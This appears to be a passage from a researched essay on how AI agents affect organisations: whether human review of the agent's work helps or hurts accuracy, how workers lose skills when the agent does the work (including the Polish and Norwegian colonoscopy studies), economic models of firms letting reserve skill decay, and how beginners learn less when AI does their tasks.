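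In this model, review can never damage good work, so the model doesn't explain Merali's result. Participants who overrated one of the strongest AI models and handed in its answer unchanged would have scored 5 or 6. An organisation needs to find out whether its workers are leaving the agent's mistakes unchecked or spoiling its good answers, because telling them to trust the agent less would help with the first problem but could worsen the second.

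Experience with AI may not correct people's beliefs about how much it helps them. Qi and Wang cite a trial in which programmers expected AI to make them over 20% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had saved them time. The tools were from 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but people could misjudge any new agent in the same way.

### What the wider evidence shows

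Consultants using GPT-4 in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* left mistakes in their work that they would have avoided without it. The experiment, run in 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026, gave some of 758 BCG consultants access to GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks the AI does well and tasks that look equally hard but that it does badly. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On a business problem chosen to lie outside it, 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received an overview of how to write prompts.

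GPT-4 is long out of date, so the boundary found in the experiment has moved. The experiment shows when AI helped or harmed consultants, but it had no group for GPT-4 alone, so it can't show whether consultants and GPT-4 together did better than either alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, corrected for small samples, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Against that same benchmark, the combination did worse by 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. It did better by 0.19 on tasks where they created something, though this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

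Who was better to begin with mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination gained 0.46 over the better of the two, and when the AI outperformed people, it lost 0.54. One team in the synthesis used the same experimental design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

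Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This may also explain part of the advantage of creative work. Merali's participants wrote and analysed rather than choosing from a list, but they still fell short of the strongest models.

The 2026 update covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made small checks. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments, so newer AI hasn't made it the norm for the combination to beat both. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this. At the support desk, this would mean giving workers the cases that depend on a phone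 call to the warehouse, instead of having them approve everything.

Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis included conditions where people learned the right answer after each case. Those conditions had an estimated gain of 0.12, compared with a loss of 0.17 without feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied feedback experimentally. Still, a desk that tells reviewers which of their changes were right gives them feedback that most of these participants lacked.

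The order of work also matters. A review of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that clinicians benefited more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging the case first. This complicates the advice to have people record a view before seeing the agent's. Clinicians who have committed to a diagnosis may make less use of good advice. Judging first can keep their views independent but still lower accuracy when the AI is the better judge.

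### Whether to remove the human check

If an agent does a task better than its reviewer and both see the same information, the reviewer may spend time making the work worse. Emanuel and colleagues made a version of this argument for medicine in JAMA in August 2026. They wrote, as quoted by Epocrates, that AI alone may soon provide better care in five basic cognitive tasks than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI. They said this prospect is "unsettling but seems probable".

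Physicians Practice (2026) reports that an AI system at Cedars-Sinai made optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. That comparison doesn't show what happens when a physician reviews the AI's recommendations, but an earlier trial suggests that working with AI may help physicians only slightly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that physicians in that trial scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most.

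Averages count all errors equally, but some errors cost more than others. The reviewer who corrected 20 mistakes and spoiled 40 good answers would still be worth having if the corrected mistakes would have cost more than about $153 each, against $60 for the new ones. That depends on reviewers catching the serious mistakes. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, studied teams that checked whether social science results could be reproduced. AI working alone managed 37%, which today's agents would probably beat, and the study concluded that expert judgment was still indispensable. But teams with AI assistance found fewer major errors than teams without it, which is a reason not to assume that a person working with an AI will catch the most serious errors. Requiring approval only for large or irreversible actions would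 protect against many severe errors without exposing every routine answer to a reviewer's changes.

Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. Epocrates notes that medical liability and regulation assume that a human is supervising, and that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. A hospital may therefore have to keep the human check even if it lowers accuracy. Where the law allows a choice, a named owner can answer for an agent without editing each case. Customers may also want a person involved. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study in which fully AI-generated beauty adverts drew 19% more clicks, but people who learned that AI had made them were almost a third less likely to buy.

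Graders may also miss what people add. A manager might delete a sensible recommendation because the client rejected it last year, and a grader who didn't know this would mark the report down. Polish can also lead graders to overrate work. In the BCG experiment, recommendations on the hard problem scored 5.9 for coherence without AI and 6.9 or 7.3 with it, even though fewer of the AI-assisted ones were correct. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that AI improved the quality of clinical documents while factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. These grading problems are a good reason to judge work by its results where possible. They are a weaker objection to Merali's findings, because the tasks were self-contained and participants had little private knowledge for graders to overlook.

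The argument that conditions change is harder to dismiss. An agent that is better than its reviewer this month may not be after a change in the refund policy. If its error rate jumped from 6% to 25%, the reviewer in the example would correct 83 mistakes per 1,000 cases and spoil 32 good answers, so reviewing every case would go from harmful to useful. But the desk's random check of closed cases would reveal such a change without anyone having to review every case. In a sample of 200, the expected number of errors would rise from 12 to 50. A change that affected only 1% of cases would be much easier to miss, since the sample would contain about two of them. The sample is also useful only if the people checking it can still work out the right answer without the agent.

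## Skill retention when the agent does the work

Skill retention means keeping an ability that a worker already has, as shown by what they can do without the agent. Skill formation means gaining an ability for the first time. An accountant who has forgotten how to close the books may need only a refresher, but a trainee who never learned has to be taught from the beginning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the loss of an existing ability deskilling and the failure to develop one never-skilling. It also warns of mis-skilling, in which people adopt an AI system's mistakes in their own work.

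### What a withdrawal test shows

If an agent gets 94% of cases right and workers approve whatever it proposes, the desk's accuracy will be 94% even if the workers have forgotten how to handle a case. Only a withdrawal test, which measures workers' performance while the agent is switched off, shows whether they have kept the skill.

Comparing the result with workers' earlier performance does not separate lost skill from changes in the work. Suppose support workers got 90% of refund cases right before the agent arrived. A year later, the desk switches the agent off for a day and they get 82% right, a fall of eight points. A randomly chosen group of colleagues who never had the agent now get 85% right, because the refund rules have become more complicated. The agent then accounts for only three points of the fall.

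Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the skilling effect as the difference in performance between people who have lost access to an AI and people who never had it. The effect is negative if those who lost access do worse. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some workers always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered dates. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm.

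A support desk could run a simpler version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in workers' error rate from 6% to 12%, it would need about 350 cases in each group, and more if workers differ a lot from one another. At six minutes a case, that is 35 hours of work per group, or $1,400. The harder part is setting aside the comparison group before everyone starts using the agent.

When workers are tested without the agent, the timing affects what the test measures. On the first day, they may do badly because they have lost the skill or because they have got used to looking less carefully. If they recover within a week, they were probably out of practice or inattentive. An organisation that needs them in an emergency still has to plan for how they perform on the first day.

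Overseeing an agent is a different skill from doing the task. It means noticing when the output is wrong, knowing where the agent tends to fail and deciding when to step in. A support worker who has forgotten how to issue a refund may still notice that the agent has refunded the wrong amount, while a colleague who can issue refunds perfectly may not know which ones the agent tends to get wrong. A withdrawal test can't measure oversight, because there is nothing to oversee while the agent is off. To measure it, the organisation has to leave the agent on and check whether workers catch errors deliberately added to its output.

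There is little good evidence on whether people lose the skill of overseeing AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and interprets their falling confidence in checking AI's answers, even on straightforward problems, as a loss of skill. But confidence is a poor measure of skill, and people may have lost confidence because they learned how often AI is wrong. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, cite a more worrying year-long study of cancer specialists, which found that expert judgment gradually dulled and called this "intuition rust".

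### The argument that skills will run down

The argument for protecting workers' skills depends on four claims: unused skills decay, workers lose practice when the agent does the work, the organisation will need the skill again, and it won't be able to restore or buy the skill in time. If any of these is false for a particular skill, the organisation probably doesn't need to protect that skill.

Skills decay without practice. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had at the end of training. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade, and when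 they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, so it doesn't show how quickly such skills usually fade.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. But when Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 pilots to fly an approach by hand, long-haul pilots, who get fewer chances to practise, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The pilots weren't assigned to long-haul or short-haul routes at random, so other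 differences between the groups may have contributed.

The best objection to concerns about deskilling comes from research on older tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that there is little evidence that AI causes deskilling, and that meta-analyses of tools such as calculators provide evidence against it. But pupils with calculators usually kept learning arithmetic, so those studies are more reassuring about tools people use alongside practice than about an agent that replaces it.

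Whether workers lose practice depends on which cases the agent takes. Workers at the support desk no longer handle the 6,000 simple cases and spend all week on the 4,000 hard ones, so they may get better at hard cases. If an agent handles every refund, nobody practises refunds. Supervising the agent may also preserve some skill, since Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their cognitive skills better if they stay mentally involved while the automation flies.

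People also give up practice by choice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask a simulated AI assistant for help. They asked more when asking carried a smaller penalty, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more, so this doesn't prove that asking caused the worse results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared AI users with a control group that had no AI. Feedback on how people were using the AI led them to delegate less of their thinking to it, but didn't raise their later unaided performance above the control group's. Both experiments were short and tested learning more than the retention of long-held skills.

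An organisation will need a skill again if the agent fails, if its work needs checking, or if conditions change in a way the agent can't handle. But some skills become obsolete. Rinta-Kahila gives the example of GPS, which has eroded people's ability to find their way, and few employers now need drivers who can navigate from a paper map. A second agent from another supplier might also replace people as the fallback. That would work well during an outage, but less well if both agents misread the same refund policy.

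The claim that skill can't be restored in time is the weakest of the four. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest kind of skill problem to fix in principle, because the remedy is to resume practice. It also describes the loss as easy to detect, but that is true only if somebody tests people without the AI. Experts generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

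The time needed to restore skill also matters less if the organisation has plenty of warning. In Caosun and Aral's model, people regain skill at the same rate as they lose it. At the rate they use in most of their examples, a worker who returns to full practice closes half the skill gap in about 2.3 years. At the slower rate they use for jobs where expertise takes about a decade to build, this takes seven years. Two years may be acceptable for a planned change of supplier, but not for a sudden failure.

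Hiring people with the skill from other firms is faster, but if every firm has let the skill go, there will be few people left to hire. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of workers who copy their more successful peers. In the model, a period of low AI prices can leave all the workers dependent on AI even after prices return to their old level, because by then few can do the work as well without it. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a real labour market.

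### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

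In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the AI. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and it remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other changes at the centres could explain the result. All the doctors got the AI at about the same time, so there was no group without it for comparison. Poland had also just suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that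 the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or hurried. The study didn't record how long they spent inspecting the bowel, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that inspection time could make a large difference to what they found.

Detection rates fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, dropping by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7% at one of them. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063). This is some reassurance for patients, but the doctors found only about 50 before and 40 after, too few to rule out a sizeable change.

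Lack of practice can hardly explain the fall, because the doctors still did 648 examinations without the AI in three months, only 18% fewer than before. Osmani doubts that people with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill so quickly, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when an AI system marked growths for them.

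Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with the AI, no better than the 28.4% before it was introduced. In an earlier trial of the same system, detection had risen by about 20% in relative terms. Something such as the workload, the mix of patients or a general loss of attention may therefore have lowered detection in all examinations, with or without the AI.

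*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through AI. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it, and measured how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Norwegian trial and the Polish study.

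| Examinations with a growth found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly after the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline after the AI was introduced.

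These results don't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart. They might have improved more without the AI, but the trial had no group that never used AI to compare them with.

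Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were tested while they were still using AI on other days, and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using AI. That would help an organisation that plans to abandon its agent. But a worker who takes over from a failed agent has usually been relying on it until then, as the Polish doctors had, so even a temporary loss of attention would matter.

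In both countries the doctors still handled the camera and watched the screen themselves. An agent that completes whole cases takes away more practice than an AI system that marks growths, so the colonoscopy results may understate the risk of skill loss for people who work around agents.

### Why a firm may let skill run down knowingly

Firms may expect their workers to lose skills and accept that loss. Singh and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already observe deskilling, and over 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. The paper's economic model of the human fallback shows why a firm might still accept deskilling. In the model, keeping a worker actively involved in work that the agent usually does better lowers output now but builds or preserves skill for later.

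Let α be the agent's output when it works, π the probability that it fails, s the worker's output without it and e the share of the work that the firm leaves with the worker. In a simplified version of the model, expected output is

(1 − π) × (α + e(s − α)) + πs.

The first part is what the firm gets when the agent works, and the second is what the worker produces alone when the agent fails. Suppose the agent produces 0.9 when it works, the worker produces 0.6, and the agent fails 5% of the time. Suppose also that the worker's skill stays at 0.6 if they do 20% of the work, and falls to 0.3 without this practice.

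| Policy | Output when the agent works | Output when it fails | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does everything, skill still 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.885 |
| Worker keeps 20% of the work | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.828 |
| Agent does everything, skill down to 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.870 |

Keeping the worker in practice reduces output by 0.057, while letting the skill fall by half reduces it by only 0.015, because the firm needs the skill just 5% of the time. A firm that cares only about average output will therefore let the skill decline, even though it knows exactly what it is losing.

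With these numbers, maintaining reserve skill becomes worth its cost once the agent fails more than about one time in six, or if output lost during a failure costs the firm at least 3.8 times as much as output lost on an ordinary day. A ratio that high is plausible for a hospital or a payment system, but less so for a service desk whose customers can wait until the next day. The skill may also be valuable because the same worker may need it to direct the agent or review its output.

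Whether practice is worthwhile depends on how much of it the worker needs. If the worker could stay at 0.6 by doing only 5% of the work, the loss from practice would be about 0.014, slightly less than the loss from letting the skill erode. But Singh and colleagues' model implies that workers need more engagement as the agent becomes more reliable, because its failures give them less practice. At the paper's illustrative learning and erosion rates, a worker needs 57% of full engagement to maintain their skill when the agent fails 45% of the time, and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. Full engagement includes close review as well as hands-on work, so these figures are not shares of the firm's output.

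In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave has reason to engage them less now if the agent will become more reliable, because it will need their skill as a fallback less often. Greater capability in future doesn't affect this choice, because it raises output when the agent works, while the workers' skill matters only when the agent fails.

Such a firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers. They have the most to learn, so each hour of practice adds more skill, and the firm doesn't yet have to pay them a high wage. The firm stops giving them practice once they are good enough to serve as a fallback, because further skill would raise their pay by more than that skill is worth to the firm.

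When workers can change employers, the firm also has to attract them. Singh and colleagues assume that all firms pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, so firms compete by offering jobs that build skills. Firms therefore shift investment towards the most skilled of the workers who are still less productive than the agent, because these workers cost less to engage and gain more from practice. In the example, keeping a worker with an output of 0.8 on 20% of the work costs 0.019, a third of the cost for the worker with an output of 0.6. The more skilled workers gain more because the model assumes that wages rise faster at higher levels of skill. The weakest workers, whom the first firm would have trained as its fallback, may then get the least practice.

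Worker mobility can reduce a firm's investment in skill as well as increase it. Workers can take their skills to a competitor, and if they give little weight to what a job will teach them, the firm bears the cost of practice without attracting anyone, so it invests less than a firm whose workers can't leave. Mobility also changes the effect of a more capable agent, which then encourages engagement because workers can learn more from it. A more reliable agent can increase or reduce engagement.

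All of this comes from a two-period model, and nobody has tested its central prediction against data on real firms. The model assumes equal pay, but its main results also held in a numerical check that let firms offer bonuses. An organisation can at least find out who still gets practice by recording which workers handle cases without the agent.

### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral look at the same choice over a whole career. In their model, a worker uses AI for a share u of the work, and skill drifts towards the worker's full potential multiplied by 1 − u. Someone who uses AI for half the work eventually ends up with half their potential. If S is current skill, output is

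(1 − u)S + (a + bS − gu)u.

Here a is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, and b is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. The term with g makes each additional use of AI less productive, because people hand over the most suitable tasks first.

In this example, the worker's potential and a, b and g all equal 1. The gap between the worker's skill and its eventual level closes by about a quarter each year. The worker discounts future output by 10% a year, equivalent to a horizon of about ten years. A manager who expects to stay for three years discounts it by 33% a year. The table shows what happens when each of them chooses how much AI to use.

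| | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work using AI | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output just after adoption | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Output in the long run | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Time until output drops below 1 | 7 years | 4.5 years |
| Total value to the worker, compared with no AI | +1.6% | −0.3% |

In the first column, which Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss, the worker ends up less productive than before but still made a sensible choice, because seven years of gains outweigh a small permanent loss later. In the second column, the augmentation trap, the manager also chooses sensibly and gains about 7% over the shorter horizon, but the worker would have been better off without the AI. The manager has usually left by the time output falls below its old level, and the worker starts the next job with less skill.

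Workers with patient managers can also fall into the trap if their skills are valuable to them outside the firm. A programmer in a city with many employers may need to pass a coding test to change jobs, but the firm has no reason to consider this when it decides how much code the AI should write.

When the AI's output depends little on who is using it, small differences in workers' starting skill can grow large. The least skilled workers gain most from the AI, so they use it more, lose skill and come to depend on it further. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start below about a third of their potential eventually lose the skill completely, while those who start above that threshold reach their full potential. The threshold is higher when the manager plans over a shorter period, so a worker who would otherwise have started just above it can end up with no skill.

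The model assumes that the AI never improves. In the first column's example, if *a* rose from 1 to more than 1.25, long-run output would stay above its old level despite the lost skill. Agents have improved so fast that a loss predicted to appear after seven years may never happen. The model also makes the strong assumption that skill falls in proportion to AI use, which the Norwegian trial does little to support. The trap is most plausible where agents take over whole tasks, then stop improving while the work still needs skilled people.

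*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole organisation, which bears the loss of skill long after the manager whose decision caused it has moved on. In its calculations, every figure the manager sees improves. The savings are more than ten times the measurable cost at the manager's discount rate, unless the firm also runs an apprenticeship. The paper argues that managers make this mistake because no account would show the loss.

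A yearly withdrawal test would provide one. In the second column's example, a test after one year would show that the worker's unaided output had fallen by 7%, while output with the AI was still about 13% above its old level.

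## Training people for work the agent now does

A withdrawal test can show what skills an experienced worker has lost, but somebody hired after the agent arrived may not have built those skills yet. For new workers the issue is skill formation, meaning whether they learn to handle a new case without help.

### The apprenticeship problem

Beginners usually learn a job on its simplest cases. A new worker at the support desk might have spent the first few months on ordinary refunds, learning the rules, the software and the odd ways customers describe their problems. Now that the agent resolves the 6,000 simple cases each week, the new worker's first case is a hard one. The apprenticeship problem is that the work an agent takes over first is often the work beginners learned from.

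According to *The training crisis* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026), AI takes over precisely the work that has traditionally trained junior lawyers. Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants who forgot routine tasks, told Lenharo that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding if they lack hands-on experience. He expects the same in accounting and law. These are informed predictions and don't measure how much beginners have lost so far.

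Beginners also learn by asking questions. Some engineers at Anthropic report that junior colleagues come to them less often, because people now ask the company's AI model, Claude, first. The senior engineer then no longer finds out what the junior doesn't understand, even if Claude's answer is just as good.

How serious the problem is depends on how much beginners learned from the simple cases. They probably learned very little from their two-hundredth ordinary refund. If most of the learning came from the first few hundred cases, the desk could set aside a few hundred for each new worker and leave the rest to the agent.

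### What the training is for

An organisation may want people to do the task themselves, to judge the agent's work, or to take over when the agent fails. Each aim needs its own practice and its own test.

| Aim | What trainees practise | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Whole cases without the agent | New cases while the agent is off |
| Judging the agent's work | Finding errors in finished work, with feedback | Seeded errors |
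| Taking over in a failure | Half-finished cases with missing or misleading information | Simulated failures |

Doing the task probably helps with the other two, since a worker who has never calculated a refund will struggle to notice a wrong one. But *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), which observed software developers working with AI, found that skill with AI was separate from general engineering experience and that seniority did not reliably predict it. Experienced workers may therefore need training in working with AI as much as beginners do. The paper recommends teaching new staff how to instruct AI and verify its work, instead of assuming they will learn this on the job.

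### Programmers and students who learned less

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether programmers learn a new tool less well when AI helps them. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request, and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the instructions also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

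The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The quiz concentrated on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, so it tested the skills for judging an agent's work more than those for writing code by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to find them.

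Results within the AI group varied enormously. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 participants by how they had used the assistant, and Anthropic reports these scores:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
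| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more able or curious ones may have chosen to ask questions, so these scores don't show that asking good questions prevents harm. The best score comes from only two people.

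In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke points out that the assistant used GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, and that half the AI group spent most of their time retyping its code by hand. When those participants are excluded, AI users were 25% faster. He also argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks.

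The trial's figures don't support that last argument. If quiz scores measure how much people learned, the AI group learned about 75% as much per task, so they would need to complete a third more tasks to learn as much overall. They worked only about 9% faster, and even the 25% speedup would not be enough. A current agent might let someone finish five times as many tasks, which could give them a broader knowledge of the software, but a beginner would still get no practice at debugging if the agent did it all.

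The assistant in this trial answered questions, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits code directly. In that study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used the agent, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

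With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but understood it less well. A manager who sees only finished work therefore can't tell which beginners are learning. The students then had to add features without the agent, much as a worker has to take over when an agent fails. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did only slightly better than those who hadn't. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the students who had used the agent did worse.

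Both experiments tested people within an hour or two, so the differences might shrink as people gain experience. A field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied learning in ordinary school lessons. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, with an AI tutor designed to guide them without simply giving the solution, or with no AI, and then took an exam without AI (Tsipursky, 2026, *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*).

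| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Guided tutor | +127% | No significant change |

A school that looked only at the practice scores would have judged both tools excellent. The guided tutor avoided the harm, so the tool's design clearly matters. But although its users did far better in practice, they did no better in the exam, so there is reason to be cautious about products that advertise a learning mode.

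### Support workers who kept some of their gains

The best evidence that AI can help beginners learn comes from a study of customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who followed the introduction of an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the 2023 version of the study, which covered 5,179 workers, found large benefits for newer and less skilled workers but no significant help for the most skilled or experienced. The final version, published in 2025, covers 5,172 workers and reports that they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant.

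According to Tsipursky, workers who had used the assistant kept some of their productivity gains during outages. Less experienced workers also seemed to have adopted ways of communicating typical of the best performers. This evidence is weaker than a randomised test of lasting skill would be, and it comes from one kind of work at one firm. But it is hard to explain if the workers had merely been passing on the assistant's suggestions.

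A separate randomised experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found that an AI assistant helped the weakest workers most. Customer ratings rose most for workers who started with the lowest ratings, and fell for those who started with the highest. However, customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem, so the weaker workers may have become more pleasant to deal with without getting better at solving problems. The experiment didn't test how they worked without the assistant, so it can't show whether they learned to be more pleasant.

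### What could explain the difference

One explanation is that support workers got feedback on the AI's suggestions and students didn't. Tsipursky suggests that a worker learns by editing a suggested reply, seeing how the customer reacts and then handling another case, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide. He presents this as a hypothesis because no study randomly assigned people to these ways of using AI.

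The skills also differ. A worker can learn to calm angry customers by copying, because a good approach works again with the next customer, whereas a student who copies the solution to one equation can't use it on the next without understanding the method. If this is right, AI suggestions should help beginners learn good habits and standard phrases, but help much less with diagnosis. Repeat contacts didn't fall at Alibaba, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

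The amount of practice may also matter, because people might delegate heavily at first and learn later. Support workers saw suggestions over many chats, while Shen and Tamkin's programmers had 35 minutes. But the students had several rounds of practice and still did worse with the unrestricted chatbot, so practice time is unlikely to fully explain the different results.

None of these explanations is very reassuring for an organisation whose agent handles whole cases. The workers Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied still dealt with every customer, and the assistant showed them good replies as they worked. Beginners at the support desk never see the agent's 6,000 cases, so they miss both the good examples and the customers' reactions. The desk could restore some of both by giving beginners simple cases and having the same AI suggest replies instead of sending them.

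### Practice without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee agents should regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations should rotate them between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They draw on earlier research but don't test these proposals. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo in 2026 that there was no established solution to deskilling.

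The case for AI-free practice is stronger for beginners. In both Shen and Tamkin's trial and Bastani and colleagues' experiment, people who practised without AI did better afterwards than people who could ask AI for the answer. Neither study compared different mixes of the two kinds of practice, so neither shows how much unaided work a beginner on the desk needs.

A desk can still work out the cost of requiring beginners to handle a minimum number of cases without the agent. Suppose ten beginners each handle 40 simple cases a week this way and take 9 minutes per case. That is 60 hours of work, or $2,400 at $40 an hour. If beginners get 10% of the cases wrong and the agent would have got 4% wrong, the 24 extra errors cost another $1,440 at $60 each.

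An experienced worker could spend two minutes checking each case, at a cost of $533 a week. If the checks catch 80% of the beginners' 40 errors, they save $1,920, and each beginner finds out what they got wrong. The whole scheme then costs about $2,450 a week, or a tenth of the $24,000 the desk saves on labour by using the agent. The figure of 40 cases is a guess, which the desk could start with and adjust according to how well beginners do on new cases without help.

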